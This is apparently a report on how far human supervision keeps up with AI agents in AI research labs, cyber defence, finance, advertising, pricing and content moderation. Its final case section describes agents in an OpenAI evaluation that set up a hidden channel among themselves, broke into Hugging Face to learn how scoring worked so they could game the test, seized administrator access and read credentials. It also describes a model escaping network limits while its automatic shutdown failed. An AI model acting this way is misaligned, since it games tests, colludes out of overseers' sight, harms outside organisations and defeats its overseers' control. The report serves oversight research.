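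The 26 per cent of the research that Claude leads is still supervised, because Claude is defined as leading a task when it does most of the work from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues object that a person can do all of this without understanding the result. The figure therefore measures how much of the research depends on the quality of that approval, but not the quality itself.

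OpenAI has published the most detail on how much work its agents do. Its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), defines an agent workday as eight hours of running time. Before June, agents in the research organisation ran for less time in total than people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 agent workdays for every day of human work. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the average at 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak.

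At that rate, a researcher's agents run for about 46 hours a day. If the researcher spent two hours a day checking them, that would leave a little over two and a half minutes for each hour of agent work. Running time can overstate how much there is to check, since an agent that waits an hour for an experiment to finish leaves little to read. But the increase from 3.1 to 5.7 in about two months is faster than the doubling every four months assumed in the earlier software company example.

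OpenAI's researchers still have a practical reason to check the agents' work, because the agents often fail. In the November report, agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours with no human intervention, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Part of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, rather than from better models. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

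Such frequent failures may help keep people supervising agents for now, since people in the experiment with silent defects seemed to check more carefully just after seeing the agent fail.

Agents are also taking over some of the monitoring. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. An agent that monitors training around the clock can catch faults that people would miss while asleep, but the researcher then sees the training run mostly through the agent's reports.

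Some informal checks may also be declining. OpenAI's researchers post fewer questions in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions because agents now solve many of the problems. This saves time, but it may also give colleagues fewer chances to hear about a strange result and notice that the experiment behind it is wrong. Traders on the New York floor kept an eye on one another in a similar way.

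People still decide which research to pursue, and high-level planning is only a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents write. Managers can also stop the systems, as they did when they paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. But restricting one system does not necessarily reduce the amount of work to supervise. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August, its researchers cut the computing power they used for Astra by 59 per cent the following week. They moved most of their experiments to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the cut.

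The laboratories meet one of this report's three conditions for having outrun supervision, since people examine only a small share of the steps their agents take. The second condition, whether harm can occur before anyone intervenes, depends on the work. A colleague can question a mistaken conclusion before it does harm. A flaw in a trained model is harder to deal with, because removing it may require retraining, and Bodkin and colleagues warn that nobody may detect it. Outsiders cannot judge from productivity figures whether limits set in advance make up for these gaps, which is the third condition.

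Ordinary software companies are in a better position as long as their agents' changes still pass through pull requests.

### What company data and public code leave out

Public repositories leave out most commercial software, including the systems that banks, hospitals and AI laboratories run. They also understate the use of AI. Bodkin and colleagues could trace it in 17 per cent of pull requests by mid-2026, but a developer who uses AI on their own computer and submits the result under their own name leaves no sign of it. The records also don't show code reviews that people did in person.

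Company data show in more detail how people use AI, but each dataset covers only one company's customers or staff, and the company chooses what to publish. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Code and benefits if people believe that experienced users supervise it well. But it also published evidence against that belief, such as lower human involvement in complex tasks.

Outside checks have been only partly successful. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026 and found that a survey of how staff used the company's model provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing (METR, 2026). In the autumn, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions,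 but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help rival developers, so readers must take a good deal on trust. Anthropic now plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff.

The largest gap in these figures is that almost none of them link review to its results. A company could trace each serious defect back through the checks it had passed and record how long people took to find it. It could also instruct an agent to sabotage an experiment and see whether the usual checks catch the sabotage. Either would show more about supervision than another count of approvals. Bodkin and colleagues discuss both ideas, which other researchers have proposed.

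### Auditing what developers understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test comprehension directly. In a "comprehension audit", independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a new training method or a large experiment, and ask the people responsible to explain it. The meeting resembles an oral thesis exam and might last up to 90 minutes. It takes place at short notice so that participants have no time to study for it, and they may not use AI to produce their answers.

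At least one person must show sufficient understanding of each important aspect. The auditors expect thorough knowledge of the design, how the software behaves and why the team made its main decisions, and good familiarity with the findings and the analysis. They do not ask anyone to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully do that.

A team that fails must stop releasing anything that depends on the work, even internally, until it can show that it understands the work. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's right to release anything. Individuals would face no punishment, because people who fear for their jobs have a reason to hide what they do not know.

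Auditors could not examine every project, so they would take a random sample. If a team fails to understand a quarter of its projects, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.75¹⁷) of finding at least one of them. If it fails to understand only one in twenty, the same chance requires 90 audits. Random audits can therefore detect a general decline in understanding, but they are unlikely to find a single misunderstood change that causes a disaster unless auditors have other reasons to suspect it.

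The prospect of an audit might do more good than the audit itself. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. But that experiment involved older kinds of automation, and a researcher running four agents at once may not have time to check more.

No laboratory has tried such audits, and their grading rules are untested. Auditors who depend on a laboratory for fees or access may hesitate to fail it. Competing laboratories may weaken the rules when a failed audit would delay an important model, so Bodkin and colleagues think requirements binding on all competitors would work best. They suggest starting with a pilot in which a failure would not restrict development or use.

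## Usage data: security, finance, advertising and content moderation

Card payments, advertising auctions and attacks on company networks leave much less time for human review than pull requests, which can usually wait for a reviewer. People working in payments, advertising and security stopped examining every case long before AI agents existed, and fixed rules and statistical models still make most of the decisions. The newer question is how much authority people are giving to agents.

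### How fast attackers move

In cyber defence, attackers set the pace. Google's security firm Mandiant estimated that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018 and 2019, and five days in 2023. In May 2025, attackers were already exploiting a flaw in a Cisco product that the company did not disclose until 25 June, according to CyberScoop. Techzine's *React2Shell exploited hours after discovery* reports that attackers began to exploit another flaw within hours of its publication on 3 December 2025.

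Intruders also move quickly once inside a network. The security company CrowdStrike measures how long criminals take to get from the first machine they enter to a second one. The average was 48 minutes in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025, when the fastest took 27 seconds. Patel, writing for Amazon's cloud business, says that attackers find exposed systems within 90 seconds and start trying to break in within three minutes. Both companies sell protection, and Patel's article promotes a firewall, so these figures may show the threat at its worst.

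Defenders take much longer. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in the devices that connect their networks to the internet, and fully fixed only about 54 per cent of these flaws during the year.

### The emergency PHP fixes of October 2026

PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, relies on a small group of volunteers and contractors for its security. In 2024 its developers found signs of a dangerous flaw, but they knew of no way to exploit it and every possible repair had drawbacks. The security team made decisions by consensus, and the work stalled repeatedly for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure".

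On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which had used an AI model in its research, reported that attackers could use the flaw to take over servers. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The repair took ten weeks. It changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code, according to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026).

The team planned to publish the fixes on 22 October but brought the release forward by a day after the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October. A developer submitted the changes at 6:30 a.m. after four hours of sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026). EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) gives the release time as 13:40 UTC on 21 October, less than 23 hours after the leak.

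*PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reports that decoy servers Amazon runs to observe attackers had already recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October. The internet company Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and hundreds of thousands within two hours.

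People responsible for websites could not work at that speed. They spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and whether it had installed properly, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #17* (2026) reports that, among customers of the security firm Qualys, organisations had fixed only 199,000 of about 156 million PHP installations after 12 hours, or 0.13 per cent. Qualys warned that more than 70 per cent of the installations might never receive a fix because many run versions that PHP no longer supports (Sugue, 2026, *Qualys offers free help after PHP2Shell flaw disclosure*).

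Some organisations switched their systems off. Security agencies had advised them to install the fixes immediately or go offline (Kelly, 2026, *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*). The British government took down 32 services, mostly as a precaution (Dowling, 2026, *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*), and some Japanese banks also went offline. Like disconnecting Knight's router, going offline protects an organisation without anyone having to understand the fault, but customers lose the service in the meantime.

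The damage was smaller than the number of attempts suggested. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*, reported that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said on 22 October that no attack had succeeded. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported on 28 October that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries. There was still no initial wave of mass break-ins, which Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, attributes to the difficulty of exploiting the flaws and to the secrecy before the release, which gave the largest web hosts time to install the fixes.

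The PHP security team kept people in charge of reviewing reports. Daubois (2026) says in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a team member reads every report and tries to reproduce the problem before the team gives a verdict. The team uses AI to check and group reports, but since July it had still worked through more than 100 that were invalid, repeated or impossible to reproduce. Its long delay came from too few people and slow decision-making.

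Haste also has risks. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of which remained because an October fix was incomplete. The early release may not have caused the mistake, since the team had worked on the repair for ten weeks.

### How much defenders let software do alone

Amazon concluded from the PHP episode that organisations should install urgent fixes within hours. Many now allow themselves seven or 30 days, and the US government gave its agencies three days. A deadline of a few hours leaves little time for a person to test and approve a fix on every machine.

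Attackers are also automating. CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, reports that between 3 October and 5 November 2026 the company's decoys received requests from AI agents that criminals were using in their campaigns. Experts at the Black Hat security conference in August said human approval was not always the right safeguard for a company's own agents, because companies will soon run thousands of them (TechTarget, *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say*, 2026).

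Security teams let software act without human approval before AI agents arrived. Antivirus programs have quarantined files automatically for decades, and WordPress, which runs a large share of websites, has installed its own minor security updates since 2013. Microsoft's security software can quarantine files, isolate machines and disable accounts without human approval. Full automation has been the default for new customers of Microsoft's main business security product since August 2020. Microsoft says these customers remove 40 per cent more confirmed malware than customers who require approvals, though the two groups may differ in other ways. Staff can reverse most of these actions afterwards.

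A calculation with invented figures illustrates why companies automate some actions and not others. Suppose an intruder left alone for half an hour causes £500,000 of damage. Isolating a laptop costs £200 in lost work, so automatic isolation is worthwhile if the chance of a real intrusion is above 1 in 2,500. Isolating a hospital's main server costs £100,000, so the chance would have to be above 1 in 5.

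Automatic defence can do harm faster than people can stop it. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. Many customers had chosen to delay new versions of the software, but that setting did not cover this kind of update. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. The company now releases such updates in stages and lets customers delay them.

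No law in Europe or the United States generally requires a person to approve each defensive action. The EU's NIS2 directive requires managers to approve and oversee their organisation's security measures, and organisations to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a serious incident. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act favours automation. From December 2027, it will require makers of many digital products to switch on automatic security updates by default, where appropriate, and let users opt out.

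### Payments and purchases

Banks also stopped checking individual payments long ago. Visa processed about 234 billion transactions in its 2024 financial year, or some 7,400 a second. Its software scores a card payment's fraud risk in about a millisecond, and the bank that issued the card automatically approves or declines the payment. People set the thresholds, investigate alerts and handle complaints. Customers can dispute fraudulent payments, so much of the harm is reversible.

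Instant bank transfers are harder to reverse. Euro-area banks must now be able to send and receive them at any hour, and the money must arrive within ten seconds. The sender's bank has to check that the recipient's name matches the account number, a limit set in advance. British banks may hold a payment for up to four business days if they suspect fraud. This gives their staff time to intervene, but only in cases that the software or the customer has already flagged.

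An AI agent may also choose what to buy. Under the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, a customer who is present signs a record of the exact goods and price before the agent pays. A customer who is absent instead signs instructions beforehand, such as a maximum price, and the agent may buy anything that fits them. A £200 limit on concert tickets caps the customer's loss, but the agent could still buy tickets for the wrong night. Nobody publishes reliable figures on how many purchases agents make without a final confirmation.

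Companies have some reason to supervise the agents they offer to customers. Aldridge and Krawciw discuss a Canadian tribunal's decision that Air Canada was liable for wrong information its chatbot gave.

EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that this right can cover an automatic credit score if the lender relies heavily on it. The AI Act will require human oversight of software that assesses people's creditworthiness, but it excludes fraud-detection software from the high-risk category to which this requirement applies. EU law therefore protects human judgement in slow decisions about individuals but mostly leaves fast payment decisions to machines.

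### What banks and investors let AI agents do

Large financial firms in Britain gave AI little independence, according to the most recent detailed official survey. In 2024 the Bank of England and the FCA asked 118 firms about their use of AI. Of the uses they reported, 55 per cent involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. Only 34 per cent of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46 per cent said they understood it only partly. The survey predates most use of AI agents, so it is a baseline rather than a current estimate.

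Small investors can now hand over more of their trading to AI agents. The brokerage Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 trading accounts run by agents by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. The figure does not show how much money these accounts hold, how often they trade or how many owners approve each order. Brokers must still run the same automatic checks on agents' orders as on any others.

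Wang and Saxena rated 15 published designs for trading agents. No paper described a way to stop trading without first waiting for the language model to respond. Seven projects had released code, and none of that code enforced a limit on losses or positions outside the model. However, none of it could place real orders, so anyone who used it would have to connect it to a broker and could add limits then.

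They also tested three commercial language models on a hoax from 2000, when people made most trading decisions. A fake press release about the technology company Emulex had cut its value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. All three models sold their whole position after reading it. In a simulated market with no false news, 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent.

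A large number of agents may add little variety of opinion. Wang and Saxena cite a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasters that a group is worth:

independent forecasters = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the size of the group and r is the average correlation between any two members' errors. When r is about 0.68, ten forecasters count as 1.4 independent ones, and even a thousand would count as fewer than 1.5. If trading agents resemble these forecasters, 150,000 accounts that rely on a few models could react to bad news much like one very large trader. No broker would then see anything unusual in its own customers' small orders.

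Some officials share this worry. According to Wang and Saxena, the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could set off a market meltdown, and Democrats on a US House committee sent the SEC 13 questions about herding by such agents.

### Why several authors expect bounded autonomy

Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents assisting staff, monitoring markets and carrying out trades within tight limits while people keep the main decisions. Gong reasons that portfolio management is a series of steps rather than a single prediction. A manager gathers information, weighs it, chooses an action and follows the results, subject to risk limits and the firm's own rules. A firm can automate some of these steps and leave the others to people. Gong's framework also treats how much autonomy an agent has and how visible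 it is to supervisors as design choices, separate from how intelligent the model is.

This account of large firms is plausible, and the low share of fully autonomous uses in the British survey fits it. But Gong's model is conceptual, and its small empirical test examines how share prices react to news about AI agents, not how firms supervise them. A firm can also call an agent "supervised" when staff approve nearly everything it proposes.

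The evidence on governance is less reassuring. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72 per cent of US banks lacked either kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures. In a poll by Aldridge and Krawciw, 88 per cent of finance professionals said their firms had no working framework for governing AI agents. The poll was open to anyone on LinkedIn who chose to answer, so the figure may be far from the true share. If it is even roughly right, the limits on AI agents in many firms are informal.

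Aldridge and Krawciw propose a way to supervise a model that keeps changing after approval. The firm would track a quantity called regret, which measures how much the strategy's objective depends on information about costs, and raise an alarm if regret moved away from the approved level. Staff could calculate an upper bound on regret from the observed costs and decisions, without looking inside the model. This would partly make up for their poor understanding of the model, but Aldridge and Krawciw have tried the alarm only on artificial data.

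### Blockchains, where no one venue can call a halt

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many independent computers maintain. On Ethereum, one of the largest, these computers add a batch of transactions about every 12 seconds. Ethereum can also hold programs that lend money or exchange one cryptocurrency for another without any staff. Other programs monitor these programs and trade whenever they can make a profit.

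Automated activity dominates some of these markets. Visa and a data firm estimated that ordinary users accounted for about 7 per cent of stablecoin transfers by value in April 2024, or $149 billion of $2.2 trillion. Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies that aim to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Automated programs and large traders made most of the other transfers. Most of these programs follow fixed rules, and nobody knows how many AI agents now operate among them.

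Harm can happen very quickly. US prosecutors accused two brothers of taking about $25 million from other people's trading programs in about 12 seconds in April 2023. Whether or not this was a crime, the programs' owners had no time to respond. The brothers denied the charges, and their trial ended without a verdict in November 2025.

Transfers are final unless enough people agree to intervene, which sometimes happens. In May 2025 thieves took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The operators of Sui's computers refused to process transfers from accounts that held about $160 million of it, and later voted to return the money. The companies that issue the main stablecoins can also freeze them. Such rescues require a small group to have the power to intervene, and many blockchains are designed to prevent any small group from having it.

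The EU's law on cryptocurrency markets requires exchanges and other companies to hold a licence, but it does not apply to services that run without any intermediary. Where no company is responsible, regulators cannot order anyone to put a person in charge. A user's best protection is to give an agent access to only a small sum.

### Online advertising

When somebody opens a web page, software can auction the advertising space before the page finishes loading. Bidders typically have about a tenth of a second to respond, and nobody has ever approved these bids one by one. In 2022 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which campaigns against this system, estimated that such auctions in the United States and Europe shared data about people's online activity 178 trillion times a year, or more than 5 million times a second.

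Advertisers choose a budget, an audience and a list of places to avoid, but they seldom see where their money goes. The US Association of National Advertisers found in 2023 that the average campaign in its study appeared on 44,000 websites. Looking at each site for ten seconds would take about 122 hours. In 2020 the British advertisers' association ISBA and the accountants PwC reported that, after more than a year of tracing payments between advertisers and publishers, they could not account for 15 per cent of the money. Better records helped cut this to 3 per cent in a second study.

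Advertising platforms now automate decisions that had been left to people. Google's Performance Max and Meta's Advantage+ can choose the audience, place the advertisement and alter its wording or images. Meta said in October 2025 that advertisers were spending at a rate of $60 billion a year through its most automated tools. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that, by the end of 2026, Meta wanted businesses to be able to advertise by supplying only a product picture and a budget.

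The main limit set in advance on automated advertising is the budget. Google may spend up to twice an advertiser's average daily budget on a busy day, but no more than 30.4 times that budget in a month. An advertiser who sets £100 a day can therefore lose at most £200 in a day and £3,040 in a month, however badly the software performs. In April 2023 a fault caused Meta's system to spend many advertisers' daily budgets within hours, often at inflated prices. The caps limited the losses, and Meta later gave refunds. A refund cannot undo the effect of a misleading advertisement on people who have already seen it.

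The software that screens advertisements protects the public less reliably. Google said that it blocked or removed 5.1 billion advertisements in 2024, most of them before anyone saw them. In 2025 Reuters reported that, according to internal Meta documents, the company banned advertisers only if its software was at least 95 per cent certain of fraud, and charged suspected fraudsters below that threshold higher prices. Meta said the documents gave a selective picture. If the report is accurate, people had kept control of the system but set a threshold that left much of the risk with the public.

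EU law requires platforms to label advertisements and the largest platforms to keep a public archive of them, but it does not require a person to approve an advertisement or a bid.

### Pricing software

In 2011, two Amazon booksellers' simple pricing programs raised the price of a new copy of a biology textbook to $23.7 million before anybody corrected it. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, while the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Prices changed once a day, and each round multiplied them by about 1.268, so they doubled roughly every three days. The fault was easy to explain and people had days to notice it, but nobody was looking. A simple price ceiling would have prevented it.

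Nobody bought that book, but in December 2014 a fault in a program called RepricerExpress cut the prices of thousands of products on Amazon's British site to one penny each for about an hour. Amazon cancelled most of the orders, but some goods had already left its warehouses, and several small firms reported losses of thousands of pounds.

Pricing software can also harm customers when it works as its owner intended. The economists Alexander MacKay and Zach Brown studied five online retailers of allergy medicines and found that some could change prices every hour and others only once a week. In their model, faster pricing can raise prices even without collusion, because slower firms know that a rival's software will match any cut. This can happen even if the software doesn't learn and staff understand it fully, so reviewing more prices would not prevent it.

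The US Department of Justice sued the software company RealPage in 2024 over programs that recommend rents to competing landlords. It alleged that RealPage encouraged landlords to accept the recommendations automatically. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage, which did not admit wrongdoing, would stop using competitors' recent private data but would not have to make a person approve each rent. EU law likewise lets shops set prices automatically, though they must tell customers when they have personalised a price.

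### Content moderation

Social media companies take down far more material than their staff could review. TikTok removed about 189 million videos in the second quarter of 2025, and software removed 164 million of them (87 per cent) without a human decision. TikTok said the removals were about 0.7 per cent of uploads, which implies some 27 billion uploads in three months. Watching each for ten seconds would take roughly 150,000 full-time staff. Moderators handle difficult cases, appeals and the examples that train the software. In August 2025, TikTok put hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk as it moved more of the work to AI.

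Much of this automation is old. In 2007, YouTube introduced Content ID, which compares uploads with copyright owners' files. Newer systems use language models to interpret posts, but they still mostly classify one item at a time, so they are not AI agents.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain each restriction to the user and to send a record of it to a public database. Platforms must state in the record whether software detected the material and whether software made the decision. Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs examined 156 million records from the database's first two months in 2023. Most of the decisions were automated, but X reported that it used no automation. Amaury Trujillo and colleagues compared the records of the first 100 days with the platforms' separate transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, with the most at X.

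A single percentage for the whole database would therefore mean little. Platforms classify their own decisions, and some record far more per user than others. The database also covers only restrictions, so it omits cases where software examines a post and leaves it up, although that decision may be the one that causes harm.

Error rates depend heavily on how a company counts errors. TikTok restored about 7.4 million videos in the second quarter of 2025, equal to 4 per cent of the number it removed. Meta estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. The companies measured different things, since TikTok's restored videos include only the errors that someone found.

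In the first half of 2021, copyright owners made about 722 million claims through Content ID, more than 99 per cent of them using software. Users disputed 3.7 million claims, or 0.5 per cent, and won about 60 per cent of those disputes, so the known errors came to 0.3 per cent of claims. The true error rate could be much higher. Some users who did not complain may have accepted a correct claim, but others may have missed the notice or been afraid of losing their account. An appeals process finds errors only when users know about them and think complaining is worth the trouble.

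In January 2025, in response to its own error estimate, Meta limited most automatic removals to serious violations and required its software to be more certain before acting. It later reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States. This shows that a company can change the limits on a system that makes millions of decisions a day. Critics say the change also let more harmful posts stay up, so fewer wrongful removals do not prove that moderation improved overall.

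The Digital Services Act requires human involvement only after a platform has made a moderation decision. Large and medium-sized platforms must let users complain about these decisions, and must have qualified staff supervise the handling of complaints rather than decide them by automated means alone. Other rules add time pressure. In the EU, platforms must remove terrorist material within an hour of an official order. In the United States, they must remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request.

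Moderators can restore a wrongly removed post, although a news report may have lost its value by then. A harmful video can spread before anyone removes it, and copies may survive elsewhere. People can therefore intervene soon enough for many removals, but too late for material that spreads quickly.

### The three measures compared

Across these sectors, low review coverage has done the least damage where customers can recover their money or firms can cap their losses. Blockchains come closest to meeting all three conditions for outrunning supervision, because programs act within seconds, transfers are usually final and no common rule sets limits. Agents run by private investors raise a similar concern, though brokers and exchanges still limit their orders.

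| Field | What mostly decides | Review coverage | Intervention time | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | Older programs, with agents spreading on both sides | No public figure for automatic isolation or updates | Attacks take minutes to hours, fixes often take weeks | No regular measurement |
| Card and bank payments | Older programs | Very low before payment, exact share unknown | Too long for instant transfers, but customers can dispute card payments | Staff can usually trace a payment, but there are no data on how well they understand fraud scores |
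| AI in banks and funds | People with AI assistance | Only 2% of British uses fully autonomous in 2024, no comparable figure for agents | Firms rarely report it | 46% of British firms had only partial understanding in 2024 |
| Agents trading for private investors | AI agents | No data on how many orders owners approve | Too long for a sudden fall in prices | No data |
| Blockchains | Older programs, share of AI agents unknown | Very low for automated trading, no overall figure | Harm within seconds, rescue in hours or days if at all | Code is often public, but few users can read it |
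| Online advertising | Older programs and newer AI tools | Close to zero for bids, unknown for AI-written advertisements | Hours or days, with budgets limiting the loss | Partial, since advertisers cannot trace all spending |
| Pricing | Mostly older programs | No general data | Hours or days, adequate only if someone is watching | High for simple rules, unknown for learning programs |
| Content moderation | Software for most removals | About 13% of TikTok's removals involved a human decision in mid-2025 | Minutes to days, too long for material that spreads fast | Users receive a reason, but true error rates are unknown |

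## Case reports: when AI agents acted before anyone stopped them

Usage data show how much authority people give AI agents, but not how long people take to notice when an agent misuses it. The best evidence on that comes from a few incidents in 2025 and 2026. As with the trading failures, the important details are how fast the harm happened, who noticed it, what stopped it and how much of it people could undo.

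### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that many developers share. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran the test in sandboxes that should have had no internet access and switched off some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full ability. An unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent took most of the actions that followed.

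Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages through a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

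The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, according to OpenAI. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93 per cent were among these 198. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the expected answers. But their reasoning shows that they expected the scoring software to check how they got those answers, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. METR understands that OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

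The agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours they gained administrator-level access to several groups of the company's computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. The company cut off the agents on 13 July and used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a job that would usually take days.

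Hugging Face reported the attack to the police and published a statement on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI did not know either, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether its own data was safe.

### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave one another messages and reach the internet, and an internal team notices some of this |
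| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the test, and the on-call team advises that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out the shared service. Staff find that agents had taken administrator control of it, and rebuild it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
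| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests, five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The agents had internet access for more than 11 days before OpenAI stopped them, and 22 days passed between the June and July alerts. Staff examined the agents' activity twice in that time but misjudged how serious it was. The managers in charge of incident response did not know that the agents were communicating, or why that mattered.

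During the final delay, which lasted five and a half hours on 19 July, agents took control of more of OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored passwords and keys. Staff later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials, but it could not undo the agents' copying of four private code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents also reached five customer datasets, but that Hugging Face's users received no unauthorised changes to its software.

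OpenAI responded by restricting its research network and expanding its use of software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a flag. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but it is easier to show that a monitor catches a known failure than an unfamiliar one.

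### The September escape and the pause

On 20 September, soon after the new arrangements took effect, a research model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. The monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

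OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the training was safe, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The monitoring worked, but the internet restriction failed, and the shutdown that should have followed detection also failed.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It dates the pause from 20 September, although it first stopped only the affected run and later extended the pause to other work. OpenAI gave up training time while in a fierce race with other companies, which counts against the view that competition always overrides caution. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety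 documents before they continue such training, but concedes that these documents cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

Training resumed without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers, they still found weaknesses.

### How 35 seconds compares with trading

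OpenAI can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that this system covers all the company's research workloads and also stops their output if the system itself fails. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

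Thirty-five seconds is slow for automated trading. Brokers' automatic checks block bad orders within microseconds, before they can do harm. In 35 seconds, Knight Capital's router would have made about 50,000 trades and lost roughly $6 million.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were much slower. Dubach reports about 17,600 recorded actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of two or three a minute. At that pace, they would have taken one or two more actions in 35 seconds. But they were faster at their busiest, and one action can do a lot of damage.

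The 35 seconds also count only from the moment somebody decides to intervene. Tyler Capital's staff spent most of the half hour before they used their kill switch reaching that decision. If OpenAI's staff had ordered a halt as soon as they acknowledged the September alert, and the new system had worked, the run would have ended less than 19 minutes after the escape. On 19 July the system would have helped little if staff had still needed hours to decide.

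As in trading, stopping a model does not undo what it has done. Stolen passwords keep working until their owners cancel them, and a program that an agent has left on another company's server can go on running. OpenAI's system is also limited to the company's own research and does not cover the agents that customers run.

### Agents that deleted or published things at work

The incidents at OpenAI involved unreleased models and tests with reduced safeguards. Agents have also caused trouble in ordinary work.

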